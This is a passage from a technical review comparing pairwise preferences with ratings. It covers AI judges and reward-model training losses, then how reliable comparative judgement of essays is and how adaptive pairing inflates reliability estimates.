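The formats disagreed in 59% of cases for people and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps the two figures.) Most of these disagreements involve a tie. If a judge gives two answers a 5, which counts as a tie, but slightly prefers one when choosing between them, the case counts as inconsistent even though the judgements don't contradict each other. Ratings produced ties in 41% of people's comparisons and 57% of GPT-3.5's. In the choice format, Bansal and colleagues also recorded a tie whenever swapping the order of the answers changed GPT-3.5's preference.

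Even when neither format gave a tie, ratings and choices agreed on the winner only 66% of the time for people and 62% for GPT-3.5, when random answers would agree half the time. Some of the human disagreement is between people rather than formats, since different crowdworkers did the ratings and the choices. Even within the choice format, a fourth worker matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit when just one side said "equal". Workers' explanations suggest that the format mattered too. For one pair, workers making choices preferred the denser answer to a dull one, while those giving ratings penalised the denser one for not following the instructions.

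Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the results with answers from an older OpenAI model, the model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the one trained on ratings by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 points for choices and 5.0 for ratings. They conclude that an evaluation favours the reward model trained on the same format. But with 553 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point gap in the second evaluation is within the margin of error. The choices cost $600 to collect and the ratings $150.

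### Experts and AI judges in 2026

Newer studies have had the same judges use both formats, so differences between people don't distort the comparison. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings by single scores and by pairwise choices. They agreed with each other more when choosing than when scoring in at least 14 of the 15 combinations of painting category and criterion. The advantage was largest for overall quality and artistic conception, and smallest for colour. This suggests that comparison helps most where the criteria are vague, as they often are for the helpfulness of an AI answer.

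*Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested two AI judges on 300 situations with six pieces of advice each. When the judges scored two traits of each piece separately, they agreed 75% of the time on which of two pieces ranked higher. When they compared each piece with advice written by a person, agreement rose to 88%. Two judges can agree because they share a bias, so agreement with people matters more. Direct comparison matched the majority of human judges 73% of the time, against 63% to 69% for separate scores.

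The same study found less need for comparisons when judging overall quality. Separate scores had a reliability of 0.59 for answers from one model and 0.78 for answers from different models. We would expect this if answers from different models differ more in quality, because a coarse or noisy score can still separate answers that are far apart.

An older result agrees with the study of advice. According to *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026), Raina and Gales asked ChatGPT-3.5 in 2024 to judge the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Pairwise choices correlated with true difficulty at 0.40, and direct ratings at 0.18. But placing a question on a scale takes several comparisons, so part of this advantage may come from more judgements per question.

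### Reward models trained on matched data

Agreement between judges only indirectly shows what a reward model can learn. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings with pairwise choices by training reward models on both, using the same prompts and answers. Annotators saw a prompt with two answers and rated each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

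Three to five annotators judged most pairs. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair, removed pairs where even those three were far apart, and dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs. Agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, mostly because the filtering removed disagreements.

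The ratings trained a regression reward model, which learns to predict an answer's helpfulness score by minimising the squared error. The preferences trained Bradley–Terry models with three different losses. If gap is the score of the preferred answer minus that of the other, and m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the losses are

plain loss = −ln σ(gap)

margin loss = −ln σ(gap − m)

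scaled loss = −m ln σ(gap)

Here σ(x) is the logistic function, so the plain loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose annotators called an answer "much better" than another and the reward model scores it one point higher. The gradient that widens this gap has a magnitude of 0.27 under the plain loss, 0.88 under the margin loss and 0.81 under the scaled loss. At a gap of five points, the magnitudes fall to 0.007, 0.12 and 0.02. The margin loss has the largest gradient there because its gradient approaches zero only when the gap is well above three points, even though the annotators' labels don't define what a point is.

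The table shows each model's score on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the reward model must give the better of two answers the higher score. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Loss | Trained on preferences alone | Trained on ratings first |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The regression model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, which is 0.3 points above the best model trained on preferences alone. This difference is smaller than the sampling error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. The model that combined ratings and preferences did best, and extrapolating the change in its weights raised its score to 94.1.

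The ratings and preferences were not independent, which limits what we can conclude from this comparison. Annotators saw both answers while rating them, so the ratings had some of the advantages of direct comparison, and they chose a preference just after giving the ratings. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the final preference. The preferences still added detail, because annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

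The scaled loss makes a pair's weight depend on the result. This biases the scores, as it does in rank breaking, because the truly better answer tends to win by more. Suppose A is better by one standard deviation of the comparison noise, and judges say "much better" whenever the perceived gap exceeds that amount. Counting those judgements three times raises A's apparent win rate from 84% to 90%. RewardBench can't detect this exaggeration because it measures only which answer scores higher.

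Ratings also make it possible to filter answers by a fixed cutoff, a benefit the accuracy figures don't measure. The regression model's scores mostly stayed within the annotators' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best Bradley–Terry model's scores on RewardBench ran from −33.5 to 2.7, and a developer can't set such a cutoff on them because their zero point is arbitrary.

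A choice between two answers may carry most of the information about their order. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed a later dataset, HelpSteer3, and found that binary preferences carried most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, while scores added a modest amount. This test favours binary preferences because the combined preference is also a preference. The analysis doesn't measure how well ratings show whether an answer is good enough to use.

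### Ties and degrees of preference

We can extend the 64% calculation to choices with more than two options. A judge who can say "slightly better" or "much better" also reports roughly how large the perceived gap is, which recovers some of the information lost when only the sign of the gap is recorded. The shares of information below assume evenly matched answers and ideally placed boundaries between the options.

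| Options | Share of the information in the exact perceived gap |
|---|---|
| Better, worse | 64% |
| Better, tie, worse | 81% |
| Two degrees of better and of worse | 88% |
| Three degrees of better and of worse | 94% |

Allowing ties helps because judges no longer have to guess. With the ideal boundaries, they call 46% of evenly matched pairs a tie, and the remaining choices are more reliable.

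How the developer treats ties also matters. If the developer discards them and fits the normal-noise model to the remaining comparisons, small gaps come out at about 1.5 times their true size, and a gap of two standard deviations at 1.3 times. If the developer counts each tie as half a win for each answer, gaps across this whole range come out about 15% too small, which does less harm because the error is nearly uniform.

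Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, generalise the half-win. They turn each option into a number z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie and 0.75 for "slightly better", and train with

loss = −z ln σ(gap) − (1 − z) ln σ(−gap)

When z = 1, this is the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which always pushes the scores further apart. When z = 0.75, the push stops once the model gives the preferred answer a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. Liu and colleagues point out that developers can waste a lot of information without such a method. The Llama 3 team, for example, collected four degrees of preference, but treated the top two as the same and discarded the pairs labelled with the other two.

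The method assumes that the average label for a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. Without such instructions, the assumption can fail. For example, if judges use the ideal boundaries for ties, an answer that would win 84% of forced choices gets an average label of 0.80 instead of 0.84.

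Their experiments don't test this assumption, because the labels didn't come from people. Liu and colleagues used a strong reward model to calculate a preference probability for each pair and then drew labels with the correct average. Most of the improvement over binary labels came from adding a tie as a third level. A one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 76.7% on RewardBench when trained on binary labels, 80.2% with three levels, 81.0% with five levels and 81.9% with the exact probabilities. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 82.4%, 85.8%, 85.8% and 87.0%.

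A second experiment kept the number of training pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench changed little and in no consistent direction as the share rose from zero to 75%, even though this removed three quarters of the decisive pairs. With ties alone, accuracy fell to 50% or below, because a model that gives every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. Ties reduced overconfidence more clearly. When a quarter of the pairs were ties, the error in predicting the true probabilities fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for the Llama model and from 6.48 to 0.60 for the Gemma model.

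Another approach is to model ties explicitly. In the Rao–Kupper model, a version of Bradley–Terry from 1967, A wins with probability

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + λe^(s_B))

where λ is at least 1. B's chance of winning has the same form, and whatever probability remains is the chance of a tie. If λ is 2, equally good answers tie a third of the time. Liu and colleagues consider this too complicated for reward models, which don't need to predict ties, and note that five levels would need more parameters. On the other hand, estimating λ from the data lets the developer learn how readily judges declare a tie instead of assuming it.

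### Inferring strength from response times and agreement

Asking judges for degrees of preference takes extra effort, and they may use the labels inconsistently. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) tries to infer the strength of a preference from data developers may already have, such as how quickly the judge decided. People tend to choose faster when their preference is strong, but some people are faster than others and some texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, such as those made by one judge.

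Within each group, the method ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest. It then fits a Plackett–Luce model in which each comparison's score is the gap between the scores of its preferred and rejected answers. A dummy item with a score of zero always comes last, so training pushes every gap above zero. Suppose the reward model gives the faster of two comparisons a gap of 2 and the slower one a gap of 1. The observed order then has a probability of 0.49. If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be 0.22, so training favours a larger gap for the faster choice. With only one comparison in a group, the loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss.

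In simulations where response times reflected the strength of a preference, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of Bradley–Terry with 61% to 83% of the data. It did not work with the response times in MultiPref, a dataset of 227 crowdworkers' preferences between AI answers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that these times were uninformative because annotators also had to record the strength of their preference, fill in several categories and justify their choice.

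They also tried two other signals of preference strength on the same data. Ranking comparisons by whether annotators had called the preference "clear" or "slight" improved the score on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ranking them by how many of four annotators agreed improved it by 3.0 points and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. However, measuring agreement required four annotators for every pair, so this did not save judgements.

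## How reliable comparative judgement of essays is, and how adaptive pairing inflates the figure

A standard error measures how precise a fitted score is if the judges follow the model, but not whether a second panel of judges would give the same essays similar scores, which is what examiners want from a reliable assessment. Education researchers have estimated the reliability of comparative judgement in more than a hundred exercises. Some of the highest estimates came from *adaptive comparative judgement*, which inflates the figure by using earlier results to choose which pairs the judges see next.

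### From script to score

Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) ran one of the largest early exercises for the English exam board AQA, reported in *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order*. They randomly sampled 564 essays from a geography exam on whether "soft" engineering manages river floods better than "hard" engineering. They removed the marks, the examiners' comments and anything that could identify a student, then put the essays on a website.

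The judges were 23 teachers and examiners. Most attended a training day, and the others had a telephone briefing of about 40 minutes. They compared the essays in pairs on the website without a mark scheme, using two short statements of what matters in geography. The median decision took 133 seconds. Over fifteen days the judges made 3,519 comparisons, which is 2.2% of the 158,766 possible pairs. Each essay appeared in about 12.5 comparisons on average.

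Software then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gave the worst essay a score of −12.7 and the best a score of 10.5. The fit also helps to check the judges by showing whose decisions were improbable given everyone else's, and one judge stood out clearly. Judges who taught only younger classes were less consistent with the panel, and slower judges tended to be less consistent too.

### Scale separation reliability

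Whitehouse and Pollitt reported a reliability of 0.97. Their figure is a *scale separation reliability* (SSR), the estimated share of the variance in fitted scores that is true variance and not error:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD² is the variance of the fitted scores, and MSE is the mean of their squared standard errors. If the variance is 4 and the MSE is 0.8, the estimated true variance is 3.2 and the SSR is 0.80. For the geography essays, the variance was 24.6 and the MSE 0.66.

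When the model holds, the SSR predicts how strongly the scores would correlate with those from a second, equally large set of comparisons. The SSR depends on how much the essays vary in quality as well as on the judging. If the MSE is 0.8 but the essays are more alike, with a true variance of 0.8, the SSR is only 0.50.

The SSR is weak because both of its inputs come from a single fit, without comparing one group of judges with another. Suppose some judges reward knowledge and others reward argument. The fit treats their disagreement as random noise that more comparisons will average out, but a new panel with a different mix of judges might produce different scores. Anything that spreads the scores further apart also raises the SSR, unless the standard errors grow in proportion.

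### Split-half reliability

*Split-half reliability* tests agreement between judges directly. Researchers divide the judges at random into two halves, fit separate scores to each half's comparisons, and correlate the two sets of scores. They usually repeat this for 100 or more random divisions and report the mean or median correlation.

Each half has only half the data, so the correlation between them underestimates the reliability of the full set of scores. A common correction is the Spearman–Brown formula, 2ρ/(1 + ρ), which raises a split-half correlation ρ of 0.70 to 0.82. Statisticians derived it for tests made up of separate questions, so it is an approximation here.

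Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, compared the SSR with the split-half correlation in assessments by 26 groups of judges. They concluded that the SSR estimates the split-half correlation quite well, but they allowed a generous margin. After allowing for sampling error, the SSR of a single assessment could exceed its split-half correlation by as much as 0.4, a difference they called just acceptable.

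*Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025) recalculated the SSR and split-half reliability from the original decisions in 101 judging sessions. The median SSR was 0.91, and the median split-half reliability was 0.79. Much of this difference comes from halving the data, since correcting for that would raise 0.79 to 0.88. But in one session with nine novice judges, the SSR was 0.76 and the split-half correlation was only 0.26, or 0.41 after correction, so the SSR alone would not have revealed the problem.

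Split-half reliability can't reveal a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long essays. Verhavert and colleagues point out that the halves are also not fully independent, because one program chooses the pairs for all the judges. The dependence matters most when the program bases its choices on the judges' decisions.

### How an adaptive algorithm chooses pairs

Adaptive pairing is designed to avoid comparisons with predictable results. Alastair Pollitt, a former research director at Cambridge Assessment, developed the method with a project at Goldsmiths, University of London, to assess students' design portfolios. Kimbell (2021), who was part of that project, describes the algorithm in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*.

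Each round compares every portfolio at least once. The first round pairs them at random. The next three pair portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From then on, the program refits the scores after every round and looks for pairs whose scores are about 0.67 points apart. At that gap, the better portfolio should win 66% of the time, and the comparison provides 90% of the maximum Fisher information.

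In the project's main trial, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of about 350 portfolios. After 17 rounds the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67, which gave a reliability of 0.95. Whitehouse and Pollitt report that a later trial with 1,000 pieces of children's writing reached 0.96. Their own geography exercise, which became adaptive after three rounds, reached 0.97. They contrasted this with a correlation of 0.59 between markers on a similar geography question.

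The spread of the geography scores, which had a standard deviation of 4.96, is a reason for doubt. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, half of all randomly chosen pairs were more than 4.7 points apart, so the better essay in those pairs should win over 99% of the time. That is remarkably high agreement for an essay question on which markers often disagree. The fitted scores also correlated at only 0.63 with the essays' exam marks, although unreliable marking would lower this figure too.

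### High reliability from random decisions

Bramley and Wheadon (2015) tested the adaptive method by simulation in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*. Bramley worked at Cambridge Assessment, and Wheadon at No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement for schools. They found that adaptive pairing could inflate the SSR substantially. Random data could give an SSR above 0.8, even though there was no true variance and the correct value was zero.

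Suppose 160 essays are equally good and every decision is a coin toss. After four rounds, about ten essays will have won every time. If the program keeps pairing at random, one of these essays will typically win five of its next ten comparisons, for a total of nine wins in 14. Against average opponents, that record gives a score of ln(9/5), or 0.59, above the average.

An adaptive program instead pairs the lucky essays with each other and with others that have nearly as many wins. The same essay still wins about five of its next ten comparisons, but now its opponents also have high scores. The model predicts that a high-scoring essay will win about half of its comparisons against such opponents, so the score stays high. Because the early luck determined the later pairings, their results can't easily correct it.

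Suppose all the essays are equally good and, after the first round, an algorithm pairs winners only with winners and losers only with losers. The only comparisons between the two groups are then those from the first round, and the winners won all of them. The best Bradley–Terry fit therefore puts an infinite gap between the groups. Real algorithms mix the groups more, which makes the gap finite but still too large.

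The stretched scores have a larger variance, and the SSR formula counts most of the increase as true variance. The standard errors grow much less, because they depend on p(1−p) for the pairs compared, and the program chose pairs with similar scores. In the earlier example, the variance was 4 and the MSE was 0.8. Doubling every score would raise the variance to 16. If the MSE stayed at 0.8, the SSR would rise from 0.80 to 0.95, even though the judges had given no new information.

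Splitting the judges into two halves after an adaptive session doesn't remove the inflation. In the extreme example, each half made some of the first-round decisions, and both halves place the winners above the losers. An essay whose first win came from the other half is still linked to the winners by its later comparisons. The two halves would therefore produce similar scores even though every decision was a coin toss. A fair test needs a second panel, with pairs that the program chooses from scratch.

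Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, explain why the fault isn't visible in the fitting formula. The probability of a set of results is the product of two parts, one for the judges' decisions and one for the program's choice of pairs. Given the earlier decisions, the program's choice doesn't depend on the true scores, so the second part doesn't affect the fit. The same decisions on the same pairs therefore give the same scores whether the program chose the pairs adaptively or at random. But adaptive pairing makes extreme sets of decisions more likely, which makes the fitted scores more biased on average.

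Hamilton and Tawn compare this with estimating a success rate from trials that stop after a fixed number of successes. If you toss a fair coin ten times, the share of heads averages 0.50 over many repeats. If you stop at the first head, it averages 0.69. The calculation is the same, but in the second case when you stop depends on the results. The bias shrinks with more data in both comparative judgement and the coin example, but a typical essay is compared only ten to twenty times.

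### A test on real essays

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations did not represent real judging, where essays might differ in quality much more than the simulated ones did. But the evidence for such large differences came from adaptive exercises, whose scales were in dispute.

Bramley and Sylvia Vitello therefore collected new data on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam taken at 16 in England. *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* describes the essays as diary entries or blogs, about 500 words long on average. Hamilton and Tawn report that one group of 18 examiners compared the essays adaptively, with about 14 comparisons per essay. A separate group of 16 examiners compared random pairs, with about 13 comparisons per essay. Examiners from the first group also compared 20 of the essays in almost every possible pairing. Early results did not influence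 those pairings, so they gave a scale for measuring the stretch.

The adaptive exercise had an SSR of 0.97, which fell to 0.84 after correction for the stretched scale. The SSR for random pairs was 0.72. An earlier conference abstract, Vitello and Bramley (2017), *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, gave slightly lower figures of 0.82 and 0.70. In that abstract, the outside checks were the principal examiner's marks for the same essay and for a different one. The scores from random pairs correlated slightly better with these marks than the adaptive scores did.

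Even after correction, reliability was higher with adaptive pairing (0.84) than with random pairing (0.72). By the Spearman–Brown formula, random pairing would need about twice as many comparisons to reach 0.84. If the adaptive scores contained that much less noise, their correlations with outside marks should have been about 8% higher, but they were slightly lower. However, 150 essays are too few to measure such a small difference well, and the two groups of examiners may have judged differently. The study is strong evidence that adaptive pairing inflated the SSR, but it doesn't show whether the adaptive scores were any better.

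Hamilton and Tawn refitted the same data to see whether a better statistical method could remove the stretch. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores. The last column is the best guide to the true spread because it uses the combined data, with about 31 comparisons per essay.

| Method of fitting | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bramley and Vitello's original fit | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
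| Adjustment based on observed share of wins | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| Quarter of a win and of a loss against an average dummy essay | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| Adjustment based on predicted wins against all essays, strength 0.3 | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| The same, strength 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

In the original fit, the scale from the adaptive data alone was three times as wide as the scale from all the data combined. The SSR was also higher for the adaptive data alone, so adding comparisons appeared to make the scores less reliable.

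No More Marking uses the adjustment in the second row. For an essay with w wins in m comparisons, it adds 0.3(1 − 2w/m) to the number of wins, so 20 wins out of 20 count as 19.7. This keeps the score finite and works well with random pairs. With adaptive pairs, a strong essay wins only about half its comparisons, because its opponents are strong too. The adjustment is then close to zero even if the score is much too high.

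The method in the last two rows replaces w/m with the essay's predicted chance of beating a random essay from the whole set, so a high score leads to a large correction even if the essay has won only half its comparisons. But the right strength depends on how adaptive the algorithm was. A strength of 0.5 gives a plausible spread of scores for the adaptive data but shrinks the scores from random pairs too much.

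Hamilton and Tawn prefer to correct the scores with a bootstrap. They treat the fitted scores as true and simulate the exercise 40 times with the same pairing rule. For each essay, they then subtract the average difference between the simulated and fitted scores from the fitted score. In simulations with 100 essays and Swiss pairing, this removed nearly all the bias. They could not apply the method to the GCSE essays because it needs the exact pairing rule, and the details of that algorithm weren't available.

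If the true standard deviation of the geography essays were 1.9 instead of about 4.9, the same standard errors would give a reliability of 0.85 rather than 0.97. This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the true spread of those essays, but 0.85 would still be respectable.

### The developers' modified algorithm

Kimbell reports that Digital Assess, the company that ran Pollitt's algorithm, had two panels judge the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, a school qualification. The SSR was 0.95, but the two panels' results correlated at only 0.64. Two earlier studies of mathematics also used the original algorithm, and their panels' results correlated at 0.86 and 0.87, with SSRs of about 0.9. Adaptive pairing may not fully explain the 0.64, then. The essay panels may also have looked for different qualities, a difference that an SSR can miss with any method of pairing.

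Rangel-Smith and Lynch then studied the algorithm by simulation. In Kimbell's account, they generated 100 objects of known quality, ran 40 rounds of judging, and repeated each case 40 times. The SSR was too high in the first ten rounds in every case. The inflation was worst when the judges could barely tell the objects apart and the program chose very close pairs. When the objects differed greatly, adaptive pairing reached a given true reliability about ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

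Their remedy was to make the program less adaptive, so it now keeps the two essays in a pair at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart instead of aiming for 0.67. They also advise users not to trust the SSR until 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. The geography exercise used a more adaptive algorithm and stopped after 12.5 rounds.

In 2020 Kimbell asked Bramley about the new rules. Bramley considered a true standard deviation of 1.9 realistic and a gap of 1.5 sensible. He agreed that, with those values, 15 rounds would remove the inflation and 20 would give an SSR above 0.9. This settled the technical dispute, but Bramley also asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth using.

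To estimate how many more comparisons the change requires, suppose the essays' true scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9 and the program pairs essays exactly the intended distance apart. The table shows how many comparisons each essay then needs.

| How the program chooses pairs | Chance that the better essay wins | Fisher information per comparison | Comparisons each essay needs for a reliability of 0.90 |
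|---|---|---|---|
| At random | varies | 0.125 on average | 24 |
| 0.67 points apart | 66% | 0.224 | 11 |
| 1.5 points apart | 82% | 0.149 | 17 |
| 2.5 points apart | 92% | 0.070 | 36 |

The original algorithm could in theory cut the work by more than half. A gap of 1.5 saves about 30%, and a gap of 2.5 is worse than random pairing because most of the results are easy to predict. Real savings would be smaller in the first two cases, since the scores are still unknown in the early rounds. For a gap of 1.5, the calculation agrees well with Rangel-Smith and Lynch's simulations, in which the SSR was 0.87 after 12 rounds and 0.89 after 15.

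The modified algorithm therefore addresses the inflation criticism mainly by giving up some of the efficiency that justified adaptive pairing. Kimbell supports it as a compromise, arguing that users should adjust the degree of adaptivity instead of choosing between full adaptivity and none. *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, published by RM Compare, which now uses the algorithm, says users can be confident that its results are efficient and reliable. Kimbell's evidence for the remedy is a set of simulations and Bramley's agreement. A stronger test would repeat the International Baccalaureate exercise with the new algorithm and two separate panels.

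Other researchers and companies have mostly avoided this inflation by pairing at random. Hamilton and Tawn report that No More Marking stopped investigating its adaptive method. In Kinnear and colleagues' collection, the 19 adaptive sessions had a mean SSR of 0.92, against 0.85 for non-adaptive sessions with similar numbers of comparisons. They therefore excluded the adaptive sessions when they calculated how many comparisons an exercise needs.

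### How many comparisons an essay needs

Published advice ranges from 10 to 41 comparisons per essay, partly because some researchers divide the total number of comparisons by the number of essays, while others count how many comparisons each essay appears in. The second figure is double the first because each comparison involves two essays. The figures in the table are appearances per essay.

The earliest advice in the table is a rule of thumb from Wheadon. The next two rows come from Verhavert and colleagues' meta-analysis of 49 assessments, which Kinnear and colleagues summarise. The fourth comes from *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2022), and the last from Kinnear and colleagues' own data.

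| Source of the advice | Appearances per essay | Comparisons for 100 essays | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheadon | at least 10 | 500 | General rule of thumb |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 10–14 | 500–700 | SSR of 0.70 |
| Verhavert and colleagues | 26–37 | 1,300–1,850 | SSR of 0.90 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues | at least 41 | 2,050 | An SSR close to the true reliability |
| Kinnear and colleagues | at least 20 | 1,000 | SSR of 0.80 |

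Kinnear and colleagues recommend ten comparisons for every essay, which matches the common guideline of 1,000 comparisons for 100 essays. This is twice as much judging as Verhavert's lower figure, which is also ten but counts the comparisons each essay appears in. Each comparison involves two essays, so under Kinnear and colleagues' advice each essay appears in an average of 20.

The figure of 41, unlike the others, concerns how far the SSR can be trusted. Crompvoets and colleagues simulated random pairing for sets of 20 to 100 items, so they knew the true reliability, and looked for the number of appearances per item at which the SSR is unlikely to fall more than 0.10 below it. That number depended heavily on the items, and they based their advice on the most demanding case at that margin, 20 items with a true variance of only 0.5. The figure rises to 72 for a margin of 0.05 and to 112 for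 0.03. An exercise with 20 appearances per essay may well have reliable scores, but its SSR is weaker evidence of that than one based on 41.

Even for the same target, the required number depends on how much the essays differ. We can calculate it for random pairs using the Fisher information, assuming that true quality is normally distributed.

| True variance of the scores | Appearances for a reliability of 0.70 | For 0.80 | For 0.90 |
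|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 39 | 89 |
| 1.59 | 10 | 17 | 38 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 | 26 |

Crompvoets and colleagues took the middle variance from real data, 135 argumentative texts by secondary-school students about having children. Verhavert and colleagues list the same assessment with 18 appearances per text and an SSR of 0.81, which the calculation also predicts. The last two rows come close to the ranges in the meta-analysis and span much of the disagreement between the recommendations. The calculation slightly overestimates reliability because it treats the opponents' scores as known.

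A set of very similar essays can need three times as many comparisons as a varied one. Examiners seldom know the true variance in advance, but they can estimate it from a pilot. The pilot has to be fairly large, because small amounts of data tend to exaggerate the variance even with random pairs. In the simulations, each item had to appear in between 24 and 119 comparisons, depending on the set, before the variance estimate became accurate.

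Reliability depends on the judges as well as the essays. Across Kinnear and colleagues' 64 non-adaptive sessions, the number of comparisons each item appeared in explained only 28% of the variation in SSR. Three sessions had SSRs below 0.8 even though each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons. In all three, members of the public compared food (cold-brew coffee, ice cream and pizza). People's tastes differ, and more comparisons can't make them agree on one order.

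Many researchers accept an SSR of 0.7, but the correlation between two panels is often lower than the SSR suggests. Kinnear and colleagues' threshold of 0.8 allows for some of this disagreement. To find this threshold, they split each session's judges in two, calculated the SSR from one half, and compared it with the correlation between the halves. The correlation exceeded 0.7 in 32 of the 35 sessions with an SSR above 0.8, and in 25 of the 26 with an SSR above 0.85.

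They therefore consider an SSR of at least 0.8 sufficient for most non-adaptive exercises. For new kinds of material that may be hard to judge, they recommend also reporting split-half reliability, which requires enough judges and comparisons for each half to give usable scores.

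## Marks, pairs and ranked packs tested on the same essays

In comparative judgement, judges compare essays instead of marking them one at a time, and each score combines the decisions of a dozen or more judges. An exam essay normally has one marker. The high reliability of comparative judgement could come from the comparisons or from the extra judges, so a fair test has to give marking the same number of judges and the same statistical model.

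### Marks turned into artificial comparisons

In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking* (2018), Tom Benton and Tom Gallacher compared marks with pairwise judgements on the 150 GCSE English essays that Bramley and Vitello had used to test adaptive pairing. For another study, 17 examiners had each marked all 150 essays, so Benton and Gallacher could use those marks to replace the judges' decisions in the exercise with random pairs. For example, where the first judge had compared essays 131 and 20, they counted whichever essay the first marker had given the higher mark as the winner. They broke ties at random. They matched each judge with a different marker, so the artificial comparisons pooled as many people as the real ones, and they fitted the same Bradley–Terry model to both.

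They then checked how well each set of scores predicted the students' results on an English language assessment taken in school and in the whole English literature GCSE. The table gives the rank correlations, for 128 and 121 students respectively.

| How the essays were scored | Examiner minutes per essay | English language | English literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the examiner's severity and spread | 7 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
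| Mean of two marks | 14 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Mean of two adjusted marks | 14 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Mean of 17 marks | 119 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Real comparisons, adaptive pairs | 25 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Real comparisons, random pairs | 23.5 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Artificial comparisons made from marks | 94 | 0.56 | 0.65 |

Real comparisons predicted the other results no better than artificial ones. With this many students, the difference between two such correlations has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so seeing two essays side by side could still have a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely. The adaptive pairs predicted slightly worse than the random pairs, despite their SSR of 0.97.

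Comparisons of random pairs predicted better than a single mark, but adjusting each examiner's marks for severity and spread removed between a third and a half of that advantage. Averaging two marks removed nearly all of it. Software recorded an average of 3.5 minutes per pair, and each essay appeared in about 13 pairs, so the comparisons took about as long as marking every essay three times. The marking time is less certain, because Benton and Gallacher estimated it from a questionnaire about marking two questions together.

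The artificial comparisons also show how much information we lose by keeping only the winner of a random pair. They used about 13 marks per essay but predicted other results much less well than the mean of 17 marks did. If a score's correlation with other results rises with the square root of its reliability, the table implies a reliability of about 0.5 for one mark and 0.7 for the artificial comparisons. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of two or three marks would be about as reliable as the artificial comparisons.

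Marking and comparing essays seem to have rewarded much the same skills. Scores from random pairs correlated at 0.80 with the mean mark, close to the maximum of about 0.85 that their SSR of 0.72 would allow. Judges who compared essays also favoured long ones no more than markers did.

Benton and Gallacher attributed part of the success of comparative judgement to its "fancy statistics". In reply, *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics* recalculated the results of published exercises from raw scores, without the statistical model. Reliability or validity fell in only about a fifth of cases. This result is plausible when pairs are random, because over many comparisons the average quality of the opposing essays is about the same for every essay. Pooling many judgements therefore seems to matter more than the model that combines them.

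### Individual decisions in ten exercises

Pooling could hide a difference in the quality of single decisions. In *The concurrent validity of Comparative Judgement outcomes compared with marks*, Gill (2022) looked at decisions one at a time, using data from ten earlier exercises in which examiners compared exam scripts in pairs or in packs of four. Each script contained one student's answers to a paper. For every pair, Gill recorded which script the judge preferred and which had the higher original mark. The better script should usually belong to the student who did better on the other papers in the same subject, so Gill correlated each result with the difference between the two students' marks on those papers.

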